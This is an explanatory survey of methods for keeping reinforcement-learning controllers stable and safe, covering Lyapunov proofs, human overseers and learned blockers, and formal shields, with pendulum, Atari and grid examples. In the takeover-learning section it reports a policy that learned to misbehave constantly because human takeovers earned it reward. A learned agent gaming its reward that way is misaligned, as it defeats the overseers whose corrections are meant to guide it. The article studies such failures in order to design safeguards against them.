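# Making reinforcement-learning controllers stable and safe: human overseers, verified shields and classical controllers

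## What it means for a learned controller to be stable or safe

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions on a machine or a simulation of one, receives a score after each action, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to improve its total score. The method is now common in robotics. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) call it the de facto way to make humanoid robots walk, but say that the resulting controllers lack a stability analysis.

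A classical control engineer starts from equations of motion and usually proves that the machine will settle before anyone switches it on. A learned controller comes instead with a score and a record of simulated runs. It may work very well and still shake the machine apart or drive it into a wall from a starting position that rarely came up in training. Researchers have proposed many remedies and claim quite different things for them.

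### The learning loop, on a pendulum

The customary small example is a rod on a hinge, which a weak motor must swing up and balance. Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated control problems, includes one. The rod starts at a random position, and the motor can apply a torque between −2 and 2 newton metres. Write θ for the angle from upright, ω for the angular velocity and u for the torque. For a uniform rod of mass m and length l, Newton's law for rotation gives

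dω/dt = (3g / 2l) sin θ + (3 / ml²) u.

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) lists the values m = 1, l = 1 and g = 10 for this environment, so the equation becomes dω/dt = 15 sin θ + 3u. The sine term is gravity, which pushes the rod away from upright. Gravity's torque reaches 5 newton metres when the rod is horizontal, and the motor can supply only 2, so it can hold the rod still only within about 24 degrees of the vertical. To raise the rod from hanging, the motor has to swing it back and forth to build momentum.

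Control engineers call the rod, the motor and their surroundings the plant. The pair (θ, ω) is the plant's state x, and the torque u is the action. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the state to an action. Many times a second, the policy reads the state and outputs a torque, the plant moves, and a reward scores the step. The documentation of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, defines this reward as −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²). Control engineers drop the minus sign and minimize a cost ℓ, which is equivalent to maximizing the reward.

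The standard formal frame for this loop is the Markov decision process. As Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that weights future rewards. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy's value function adds up everything it will pay from a given start:

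V(x₀) = ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …

where ℓₖ is the cost of step k. Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a complicated plant, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate it.

### Stability, safety and the gap between them

A target state is stable if the plant stays near it whenever it starts near it. More exactly, for every distance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that a start within δ of the target keeps the plant within ε of it for ever. Asymptotic stability adds that the plant converges to the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which it converges. (Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use the name basin of attraction, and separatrix for the border between two basins.)

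Safety means that the plant never enters certain states. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines it using a set that trajectories never leave once they have started inside it. Before a controller is chosen, the useful notion is an invariant set, which is a set of states from which at least one available action always keeps the plant inside, though other actions may lead out.

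The pendulum shows how far apart the two properties can lie. Suppose the bearing fails at 8 radians per second, and switch the motor off. A frictionless rod that starts at rest, even standing upright, gains at most 10 joules as it falls, which makes about 7.7 radians per second at the bottom. So the switched-off controller respects the limit for ever from any start at rest. It is also useless, since the slightest nudge brings an upright rod down. (The states with no more energy than an upright rod at rest form an invariant set here, because zero torque always keeps the plant among them.)

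If the speed limit is lowered to 4 radians per second, a controller that swings the rod up from hanging and balances it will break the limit on every run from hanging, even though upright is asymptotically stable under that controller. The climb takes 10 joules. Over the last half turn, the motor can supply at most 2 newton metres times π, or about 6.3 joules, so the rod must pass the bottom with at least 3.7 joules of kinetic energy, which requires a speed of at least 4.7 radians per second. More training cannot help, because no controller can swing this rod up from hanging within the limit. The only options are to raise the limit, fit a stronger motor or give up on starts from hanging.

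The literature uses "stability" and "safety" inconsistently. Krasowski and colleagues count stability as one possible safety specification, whereas *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats stability and safety as separate requirements within one problem. The pendulum example is a reason to keep them separate.

A proof of stability normally uses a Lyapunov function, a kind of generalised energy. Long and colleagues define it as a continuous function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that decreases with each step unless the state is already at the target. If such a function exists, the target is asymptotically stable, so finding one proves stability without simulating any trajectories.

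Near upright, the hand-written policy u = −10 sin θ − ω turns the rod's equation of motion into dω/dt = −15 sin θ − 3ω. This is the equation of a hanging pendulum with friction, except that θ is measured from upright. The energy, V = ½ω² + 15(1 − cos θ), changes at the rate −3ω². It never rises, and it stops falling only at the instants when the rod reverses direction, which a standard extension of the theorem allows. But the motor must be able to deliver the torque in the formula. With a limit of 2 newton metres, the argument covers only starts at rest within roughly 10 degrees of upright. Long and colleagues report the same pattern in earlier research on this pendulum, where only small regions around upright could be verified, while learned policies managed the whole swing-up without a proof.

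A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety. If V decreases along the plant's trajectories throughout a region V ≤ c, a plant that starts in that region cannot leave it. If the region also contains no forbidden state, the same function proves both stability and safety there.

### Why training does not deliver stability

One might hope that training supplies a Lyapunov function for free. The value function is positive, it is zero at the target if staying there costs nothing, and the critic estimates it anyway. What remains is whether it falls along trajectories. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, start from the identity V(x) = ℓ(x, u) + γV(x⁺), where x⁺ is the next state: the cost from here on equals the cost of this step plus the discounted cost from the next state on. Rearranged, it reads

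V(x⁺) − V(x) = ((1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ(x, u)) / γ.

When γ = 1, the right-hand side is −ℓ. The value function then falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step, and it is a Lyapunov function. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) lists the premises of this result for the optimal policy: the target is absorbing, so the plant stays there once it arrives; there is no discounting; and the cost is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. A theorem in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control* covers any deterministic policy, optimal or not, under conditions on the cost and the value function.

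In practice, however, training nearly always discounts future costs. Westenbroek and colleagues point out that problems with a discount factor γ close to 1 can be extremely hard to solve and often need vast amounts of data. When γ is below 1, the value function decreases only at states where V(x) is less than ℓ(x, u)/(1 − γ).

This can bite even when the policy is exactly optimal. Long and colleagues repeat a one-line example from earlier control research: the plant x⁺ = 2x + u, with cost x² + u². Left alone, x doubles at every step. The optimal discounted policy is u = Kx, with

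K = −2 / (1 + 2 / (5γ − 1 + √((5γ − 1)² + 4γ))),

and the plant under this policy multiplies x by 2 + K at each step. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is about 0.42, and x shrinks quickly. At γ = 1/3 it is exactly 1. At γ = 0.2 it is about 1.38, so the optimal policy lets the plant run away. Nothing has gone wrong with the optimisation here. When x doubles, the cost grows fourfold per step, but the discount shrinks it to a fifth, so even doing nothing has a finite price, and a strong correction now costs more than the far future counts for.

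Westenbroek and colleagues also give a general condition. Let Q(x) be the part of the cost that depends on the state. Suppose that the optimal value function is nowhere more than C times Q(x), and that the learned policy's value function exceeds the optimal one by at most δ times Q(x). Then the learned policy stabilises the plant if

C + δ < 1 / (1 − γ).

The right-hand side is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Plants that are hard to stabilise have a large C, so the learner's error δ must be smaller to meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy that fails it may still be stable. It is hard to apply mainly because someone who has just trained a network knows neither C nor δ.

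A suitable cost function can remove the problem with discounting. Olkin and colleagues assume that the engineer already has a control Lyapunov function W, a function that some available action can always decrease at a given rate. Their cost penalizes large values of W and adds a further penalty whenever W falls too slowly. They prove that with this cost, the exact optimal value function shrinks by at least a fixed fraction λ per step for any discount factor between 0 and 1. The engineer must find W first, however, and the proof applies to the optimal policy, which training only approximates.

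In *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin (2021) see approximation as the basic obstacle to stability. In their undiscounted setting, the optimal policy makes the target asymptotically stable, but a neural network reproduces that policy with some error, which can destroy the stability. A known bound on the error would help, but there is generally none during online learning, because nobody can say in advance how well the chosen network will fit.

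A corrective term meant to make a learned controller stable can stop a working controller from reaching its target. A 2015 control scheme by Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha added such a "robustifying" term, with strength K, to the learned action and came with a stability proof. Osinenko and colleagues found a sign error in the proof and built a counterexample with two states, position x₁ and velocity x₂. Its optimal policy is u = −x₂, and its value function is x₁² + x₂². They assumed that the scheme's policy network had learned this policy perfectly. With K = 3 and the scheme's other constant at 1, the value function at x₁ = 0 rises for velocities between about −2.6 and −0.4. (The interval printed in their note extends to zero, which is too wide.) This rise alone doesn't prove that the plant misses its target, but setting the velocity to zero in their equations shows that the corrected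 loop can also come to rest at x₁ ≈ −0.4 or x₁ ≈ −2.6 and never reach the target.

Trained policies show milder versions of the problem. Long and colleagues note that a learned value function may not be zero at the target, and that policies often settle near the target rather than on it. One policy they trained with the PPO algorithm failed to balance a pole on a cart from some starting states. Tedrake (2024) argues in *Underactuated Robotics* that many nonlinear control problems don't need an optimal controller, and that any controller with a guarantee would do.

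### Three strengths of guarantee

Training does not ensure safety either. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the learner has to explore, and some of its actions will be unsafe while it does not yet know what they lead to. Penalties in the reward make such actions rarer, but a fully trained policy may still choose one. How much a remedy improves on this depends on the kind of guarantee it gives. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees.

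Soft constraints put safety into the objective, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward when, for example, the rod exceeds its speed limit. This needs no model of the plant, and Krasowski and colleagues find that most research on safe reinforcement learning works at this level. However, it does not prove that the controller is safe. The designer may forget a case or weight the penalty badly, and even with a correct reward the policy may misbehave in states unlike those it trained on.

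Constrained reinforcement learning is a more disciplined form of the same idea. Kushwaha and Biron describe its framework, the constrained Markov decision process, which gives every transition one or more constraint costs as well as a reward. In the common version, training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total constraint cost stays below a budget d. On the pendulum, the constraint cost could be 1 for every step above the speed limit. The engineer can then set the budget directly instead of guessing how much reward to subtract for each violation. But the algorithm learns which actions break the constraint by taking them, so violations are most likely early in training. Individual runs can still exceed the budget after training, because it limits only the average. These violations hardly matter in a simulator, but they may rule the method out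 on a machine that can break.

A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that the chance of a violation over a stated period stays below a stated limit. It needs a probabilistic model, either given or estimated from data. Krasowski and colleagues recommend such guarantees where nobody can put firm bounds on disturbances and measurement errors. Könighofer and colleagues observe that an event with a tiny chance at every moment will eventually happen, so these guarantees usually cover a finite horizon, such as the length of a mission. For example, at 100 steps a second, a risk of one in a million per step leads to a first violation in less than three hours on average.

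A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation occurs for any disturbance within stated bounds. Krasowski and colleagues call a method "provably safe" only if it achieves this in both training and operation. Their literature search returned 620 papers, of which 47 qualified. These methods require a model that covers everything the real plant can do that affects safety. The model can be much cruder than the plant, and may include behavior the plant cannot produce, but it must not leave out any that matters for safety. The proof does not cover disturbances beyond the stated bounds, such as a stronger gust of wind. The proven property is also often weaker than it sounds. In traffic, for example, engineers commonly prove only that the vehicle will not cause a collision, since no controller can guarantee that nobody else will drive into it.

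### How researchers group the remedies

Osinenko and colleagues sort the approaches to stabilising reinforcement learning into three groups, according to the tool used. The first group is shields, which discard unsafe actions before they reach the plant and replace them; the check may be anything from a person watching to a program built on formal logic. The second combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions with a model, applies the first action and plans again. Control theorists already have well-developed stability proofs for this method. The third uses a Lyapunov function to constrain or certify what the policy does. Kushwaha and Biron describe another review with nearly the same three headings, so some control researchers use this division.

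Könighofer and colleagues, who write for computer scientists, instead divide the field by where the safety requirement enters: in the reward (reward shaping), in a constraint alongside the reward (a second cost function), or in a check between policy and plant (shielding). Only shielding also appears in the scheme of Osinenko and colleagues. That scheme lists ways to obtain guarantees, so it reasonably omits reward shaping and added costs, which normally provide none. Lyapunov methods do not fit naturally into Könighofer and colleagues' scheme, which is concerned with avoiding bad states, because a plant can avoid every bad state without ever settling.

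The categories in both lists also overlap. Krasowski and colleagues describe methods that use model predictive control to move a proposed action to the nearest safe one. Osinenko and colleagues would presumably classify these as model predictive control, and Könighofer and colleagues as shielding, and both would be right. Someone judging a finished system learns more from the strength of its guarantee and the assumptions behind it than from the name of its category.

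The schemes disagree most clearly about whether a human overseer counts as a shield. Osinenko and colleagues treat an overseer who filters out unsafe actions as the simplest kind of shield. Könighofer and colleagues require a shield to follow rigorously from a formal specification and a model of the environment, and a human overseer has neither. It is safer to call the overseer a safeguard, which covers anything that restricts or corrects a learned policy, and to keep "shield" for the automatic check.

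## Having a person block unsafe actions

A human overseer needs neither a model of the plant nor a written definition of danger. Someone who doesn't know the pendulum's equation of motion can still see that the rod is about to hit a hand and press a button. A person is therefore the obvious safeguard when nobody can write down a trustworthy model. But people are slow and get tired, and a learner may need millions of steps.

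### The 2017 procedure

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a definite procedure in *Trial without Error*. It runs as follows.

1. The policy proposes an action. The overseer looks at it, together with the present state, before anything reaches the plant.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the plant instead.
3. The learner receives a penalty in place of the reward for that step, and training goes on.
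4. A program records the state, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it.
5. These records train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, the person leaves and the Blocker takes over permanently.

An action is "catastrophic" if the overseer would never accept it, even at the start of training. The overseer is supposed to block only these actions and allow those that are merely poor. For example, the overseer of a car that is learning to drive would let it go too slowly but stop it from hitting a pedestrian.

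For each proposed action, the Blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it blocks the action if the number exceeds a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than raising a false alarm, which makes the policy lose one harmless action and receive an undeserved penalty. Saunders and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many actions, and raising it only until the policy can learn the task. However, this choice relies on labelled examples, so it gives no assurance about states that the overseer never saw.

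The Blocker also has to replace each action it blocks. Ideally it would learn the overseer's substitutions too, but the experiments used simpler rules. In Pong, where the danger was at the bottom of the screen, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders it was the same action without the shot. In Road Runner the policy received a penalty and had to choose again until the Blocker accepted its action. The Blocker never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so one action was always allowed, even if every action was dangerous.

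On a physical plant, a fixed replacement action must be safe in every state where the Blocker might use it. For the pendulum, switching the motor off is safe within the invariant set described earlier, but it may not be enough when the rod has more energy.

### What happened in the Atari games

The researchers treated three outcomes in Atari games as catastrophes, since the games contain no real ones: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers watched slowed-down games for about 4.5 hours. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

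Without oversight, each of the three games produced more than 10,000 catastrophes. With oversight, there were none in Pong and Space Invaders, and the policies still learned to play well. However, the researchers had picked the catastrophes in those two games because a classifier could learn to recognize them easily. In Road Runner, oversight cut deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but that rate would still mean a thousand deaths over ten million frames.

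An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. It worked for millions of frames, until the policy reached states that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The Blocker failed to recognise the danger there, and the death rate climbed almost to the level without oversight. After these deaths, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 recorded frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths twentyfold. As a policy keeps learning, the states the plant visits keep changing, so the Blocker's examples go out of date. They suggest bringing the person back for further sessions when this happens.

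The Blocker has to stay even after penalties have trained the policy to avoid catastrophic actions. The researchers tested this with a second group of policies, which were penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the policy could gain in the rest of the game, so a catastrophe always left the policy worse off. Catastrophes became rarer, but their rate did not reach zero in any of the three games.

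To find out why, they took a policy that had mastered Pong under the Blocker's protection and counted how often it still attempted a forbidden move. The two possible causes were that the policy chose its actions partly at random and that it was still learning. The table gives the attempts per episode with randomness and learning each switched on or off.

| | Still learning | Learning rate set to zero |
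|---|---|---|
| Random choice among actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Stopping the learning helped, but removing the randomness while learning continued did not. This points to catastrophic forgetting. Once the policy avoids the danger, its recent experience contains no examples of it, and updates made for other reasons overwrite what it learned. In the policy that had mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The test covers only one game, but it is a good reason to keep a safeguard running for as long as the policy is learning.

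### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's working time C with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

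Collecting labels for a Blocker takes longer when the policy is already safe, because overseers must watch more frames to see each unsafe action. The ratio of frames to unsafe actions, ρ, was low at first because an untrained policy makes frequent mistakes. After 200,000 frames, the Pong policy had learned to avoid the danger, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseers had started with a policy that careful, collecting the same 120 examples for one very simple rule would have taken 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of nonstop watching, or 333 eight-hour working days.

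Rare states also increase the time people must spend overseeing. In Space Invaders, the first few penalties taught the policy to stay to the left of the leftmost barrier, where it could not hit anything. The overseers would have needed an estimated 70 hours to see it shoot at the other two barriers. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the learners of the time needed perhaps 100 million frames to reach all the ledges, and a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

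Steering the learner towards danger lowers ρ and is harmless in a game. On a real machine, the overseer is there to prevent exactly that, although a simulator can supply some of the dangerous examples. The paper also proposes calling the person only when the plant nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region. The program that decides when to call must then never miss a new danger, which is nearly as hard as the Blocker's task.

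### When a person can do the job

A person can block unsafe actions only if the plant is slow enough for them to react. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds to process each observation, and measured 0.8 seconds in practice. They could slow the game down, but a physical system such as a falling rod can't be slowed down.

The overseer also has to be able to see the danger while there is still time to prevent it. All the Atari catastrophes could be avoided at the last moment, so the overseers needed no skill at the game. But when an agent loses a point in Pong, the decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier, and blocking the final action then achieves nothing.

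The pendulum meets neither condition. Suppose again that the bearing fails at 8 radians per second, and that the policy has put too much energy into the swing. If the rod falls through the horizontal at more than about 7.1 radians per second, even full braking torque cannot keep it under 8, and it exceeds the limit roughly 0.15 seconds later. An overseer would have had to block an earlier torque, while the speed was still within the limit. At 7 radians per second, the rod turns through most of a full circle in the 0.8 seconds that the Atari overseers spent on one observation.

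A warehouse robot at walking pace, or a tank that takes minutes to fill, is a much better candidate. (Safety pilots and plant operators do this job in field trials.)

### Learning from takeovers

Replacing a single unsafe action works better in a video game than on a robot arm. In more recent robotics research, the operator usually takes control, steers the robot back to safety and then returns control. This gives the learner a record of what the person did as well as what they rejected.

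*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, the best-known system of this kind in the papers discussed here and one that others use as a baseline. Training starts from 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The arm then practises while an operator watches and uses a six-axis mouse to take over when the policy gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from. The program stores the operator's actions both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, and each training batch draws equally on the two stores. On some tasks, success depends heavily on the takeovers. When the researchers left them out and supplied 200 demonstrations instead, the success rate fell from 100% to 48% for inserting a memory module and to zero for fitting a car dashboard.

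Two of their tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, were too fast for a person to take over. For the whip, the researchers used 30 recorded demonstrations because real-time correction would have been impractical. Both tasks still reached 100% success, so this kind of learning can work on fast systems even when a person can't intervene in time.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that trains the critic directly on a person's takeovers. During a takeover, the program records the person's action and the action the policy proposed. It trains the critic to value the person's action at +1 and the policy's at −1. For every recorded step, it also trains the critic to value an action at γ times the best value in the next state, so the labels spread to steps where nobody intervened.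 The method needs no reward function. In simulated driving, it took between 16 minutes and about an hour of a person's time.

The researchers also tried giving a reward of +1 for each human action. The policy then learned to misbehave all the time, because misbehaviour led to a takeover, which brought the reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues similarly warn that the critic overestimates values early in training if the operator repeatedly carries the task through to success in long takeovers. Designers have to make sure that misbehaviour never increases the reward the learner expects.

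*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) moved the method to two real mobile robots under the name PVP4Real. One robot learned to drive down a corridor among obstacles and pedestrians, and both learned to follow a person. ReF-HIL, by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), applies takeover learning to an arm and adds a separate value estimate from successful human runs, which keeps the critic from undervaluing human actions. It also adds a "fence" that steers the policy's updates back towards human actions when they stray too far. The fence shapes what the policy learns but does not guarantee that the arm stays out of forbidden states.

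| System | Plant | Supervised training | Success without the person | Protection in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues) | One or two robot arms | 1 to 2.5 hours per task, 6 for a timing belt | 100%, mostly over 100 trials per task | Operator, and a low-level controller that limits commands in contact tasks |
| PVP4Real (Peng, Liu and Zhou) | Four-legged robot, wheeled delivery robot | About 7 minutes, within 15 minutes in all | 80 to 100%, 20 trials per subtask | Operator |
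| ReF-HIL (Luo, Wang and colleagues) | One robot arm, five tasks | 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success | 91.7 to 100%, 60 trials per task | Operator, who also marks unrecoverable states |

None of the three offers a hard or probabilistic guarantee of safety. Peng, Liu and Zhou argue that training is safe because a person is there to correct the robot, which assumes the person will do so when needed. Success rates are also a poor measure of safety because they don't distinguish a collision from getting stuck. In the corridor, the trained robot failed 2 of 20 trials with a person walking around it, and either outcome could count as a failure.

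Results also differ widely between laboratories. In the ReF-HIL comparison, HIL-SERL succeeded in only 0 to 16.7% of trials, against 100% in its own paper. The tasks and the robot were different, and rival researchers had adapted the code. Most HIL-SERL tasks originally had one to two and a half hours of training, while ReF-HIL needed about an hour at most. The reported spread comes from repeated tests of the final policies, not repeated training runs. The comparison therefore supports a claim about learning quickly under those conditions but does not refute the original result.

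These systems also differ from the 2017 scheme in that they test the finished policy without a human overseer or a Blocker in the person's place. If training has stopped, the policy can no longer forget what it has learned, but unfamiliar states are still a danger.

### How well people oversee

The 2017 procedure assumes that the overseer judges every proposed action on its merits. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, and the researchers scored each moment using a separately trained reference policy. The robot's current action scored almost the same whether or not people intervened. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed for several steps. Their corrections also scored worse than their own demonstrations.

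Waiting for a stall is a sensible way to help a clumsy robot, but it is too late to prevent an accident when a run looks normal until just before the damage. The participants were helping an arm finish its task, though, and people may well react sooner when something can break. Designers of learning methods already allow for some delay. ReF-HIL penalizes up to ten of the robot's own actions before each takeover, which covers one second at ten commands per second.

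Crash counts are a more direct test. In the simulated traffic of Peng, Mo and colleagues, cars with a human overseer crashed about 77 times in 40,000 steps, or 1.9 times per thousand. TD3, a standard algorithm without an overseer, crashed about 1,740 times in a million steps, or 1.7 times per thousand. The rates are similar, although the comparison favors TD3 because its average includes a long stretch after it had learned something. A person driving the whole time crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 1.3 times per thousand. The overseer therefore reduced total crashes mostly by shortening the training, and individual steps were still far from safe.

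Attention is harder to measure. Peng, Mo and colleagues state that they assume the person is always attentive. Their participants complained of fatigue when the policy's actions were noisy, because a jittering car is hard to monitor and may swerve without warning. The researchers therefore switched to a policy that does not choose actions at random. On a five-point questionnaire where a higher score means less stress, their method scored 4.7 and an older method with random actions scored 2.3. The questionnaire did not measure how many dangerous actions participants failed to notice.

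Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, lists fatigue and latency among the reasons to take the person out of the loop. In the Pong example, with one dangerous action per 100,000 observations, an overseer who spends 0.8 seconds on each observation would see a dangerous action only about once every 22 hours, and would still have to catch it.

Overseers may also trust a policy too much because it usually behaves well. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which people relied too heavily on advice labelled as coming from an AI, even when it contradicted their own correct judgement. This is only indirect evidence about overseers, because they watch a machine rather than take advice from it.

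Handing over control can itself create risks. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, cites earlier research in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the robot's hand jump abruptly. A similar jump would disturb a plant that the controller has to keep stable.

Written rules are of limited help. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) has operators complete the task themselves in the first three to five episodes, then let the robot explore, and demonstrate again after five failures in a row, but it notes that operators cannot follow this protocol strictly. A narrower instruction may be easier to follow. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), the installer takes over only to keep the robot safe and able to recover, never to improve a mediocre movement, and the system timestamps every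 takeover so that the researchers can calculate the total burden. This comes close to the 2017 rule of blocking only catastrophes.

### Learned overseers since the Blocker

Several groups have returned to training a substitute for the human overseer. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a model to predict the probability of a human takeover and gives the policy that prediction as a risk signal. UniIntervene, by Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), carries out most of the interventions itself. On real manipulation tasks, it reduced human interventions by 57% relative to earlier methods and raised the average success rate by 8.6%.

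The 2017 Blocker was meant to detect catastrophes, whereas UniIntervene is meant to detect unproductive exploration and steer the robot back to high-value states. A drop in human interventions therefore measures labour saved, and is weak evidence that the learned overseer would catch a dangerous action. In its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), the learned overseer decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand control back, but a person can still take over as an external safety backstop. That person has fewer corrections to make but still has to watch for rare dangerous actions.

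## Computing a shield from a finite model

If an engineer can describe the plant with a finite list of states, a program can work out before training which actions in each state could lead to disaster. At run time the shield only has to look up the current state in a table. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea from formal verification to learned policies. The shield protects the system during training and later operation, regardless of how fast or how well the policy learns.

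### Turning the plant into a game

The engineer first discards every feature of the plant that doesn't affect safety. In the delivery-drone example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the engineer can leave out the temperature and the drone's destination, because neither affects whether the drone hits a building. The resulting model can be finite even if the plant has infinitely many states, but it must allow everything the real plant can do.

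Next, the engineer writes down the forbidden behaviour. Often it is enough to mark some states as forbidden, such as every state in which a water tank holds less than one litre. This is not enough for a rule about time, such as Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it has opened. They write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" (G) and "at the next step" (X) to ordinary logic. For example, G(r ∨ Xg) means that at every step either r holds now or g holds one step later. A standard algorithm turns each formula into a small automaton that tracks what the rule depends on, such as how long the valve has been open. Pairing the automaton's state with the plant's state gives a larger model in which breaking the rule means entering a forbidden state.

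A shield computed from a finite model can enforce only rules whose violation shows up after finitely many steps. It can enforce "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" but not "the drone eventually reaches its target", because however long the drone has flown, it might still arrive later. A shield can still help with the second rule by blocking actions that make arrival impossible, such as draining the battery too early.

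Finally, the engineer treats the surroundings as the policy's opponent in what game theorists call a safety game. At each step the policy picks an action, and the opponent then picks one of the outcomes that wind, other vehicles or faults could produce. The policy wins if the plant never enters a forbidden state. If it can win against the worst of these outcomes, it will also keep the plant safe under the ones that actually occur.

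### The dangerous states of a small grid

Suppose a cart rolls along a track towards a wall. Its state is the number of free cells ahead, from 0 to 9, and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step, so the states form a grid of 40. The policy can brake, hold or accelerate, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the cart then moves forward by its new speed. A gust from behind may push a moving cart one cell further, but it cannot move a cart at rest. The cart crashes if it moves more cells than are free.

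The algorithm works backwards from a list of crash states. In each round it adds every state in which, whatever action the policy takes, the opponent has a reply that leads to a state already on the list.

1. The first round adds speed 2 with 0 or 1 free cells, and speed 3 with 0, 1 or 2. At speed 2 with one free cell, for example, braking leaves a speed of 1, and a gust turns that into a move of two cells.
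2. The second round adds speed 3 with 3 or 4 free cells. With four, the cart brakes to speed 2, a gust carries it three cells, and it ends up at speed 2 with one free cell, which is already on the list.
3. The third round adds nothing, so the list has reached a fixed point and the algorithm stops.

The table gives the round for each dangerous state and the permitted actions for all the others.

| Speed | 0–1 free cells | 2 | 3–4 | 5–8 | 9 |
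|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hold | hold, accelerate | hold, accelerate | hold, accelerate | hold, accelerate |
| 1 | brake | brake, hold | brake, hold | any | any |
| 2 | dangerous (round 1) | brake | brake | brake, hold | any |
| 3 | dangerous (round 1) | dangerous (round 1) | dangerous (round 2) | brake | brake, hold |

The 33 states never added to the list form the winning region, the largest invariant set in the model. The shield permits an action only if the cart stays in this region under every possible gust. At speed 3, the cart must already brake when it has eight free cells left before the wall. A check of only the next step would intervene too late.

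Computing time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions in the model. The method forbids an action only when the opponent could use it to force a safety violation, so it is as permissive as possible while still giving a hard guarantee of safety.

The drawback is that the shield treats a rare gust the same as a constant one. Without the gust, four states would be dangerous instead of seven. If a gust could also move a cart at rest, an endless series of gusts would push it into the wall from anywhere, so every state would be dangerous and the shield would permit no actions.

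Könighofer and colleagues tested an adversarial shield on a simulated drone delivering packages in a grid of buildings. They modelled a second drone as an opponent that tried to collide with the first. The learner gained reward for reaching the target and lost reward for each step and each collision. Over five runs, the shielded policy never violated the safety rule and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded policy needed. The unshielded policy eventually reached a similar reward, but it had to collide during training to learn to avoid collisions.

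### Replacing the opponent with probabilities

When the worst case rules out too much, the engineer can give each outcome a probability and set a limit on the risk. Let rₕ(s) be the smallest achievable probability of entering a forbidden state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is itself forbidden, and r₀(s) is 0 for every other state. The rest follows step by step:

riskₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · rₕ₋₁(s′)

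rₕ(s) = the smallest value of riskₕ(s, a) over all actions a

The sum weights each next state s′ by its probability. Taking the minimum amounts to assuming that the policy behaves as safely as possible after the action. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε.

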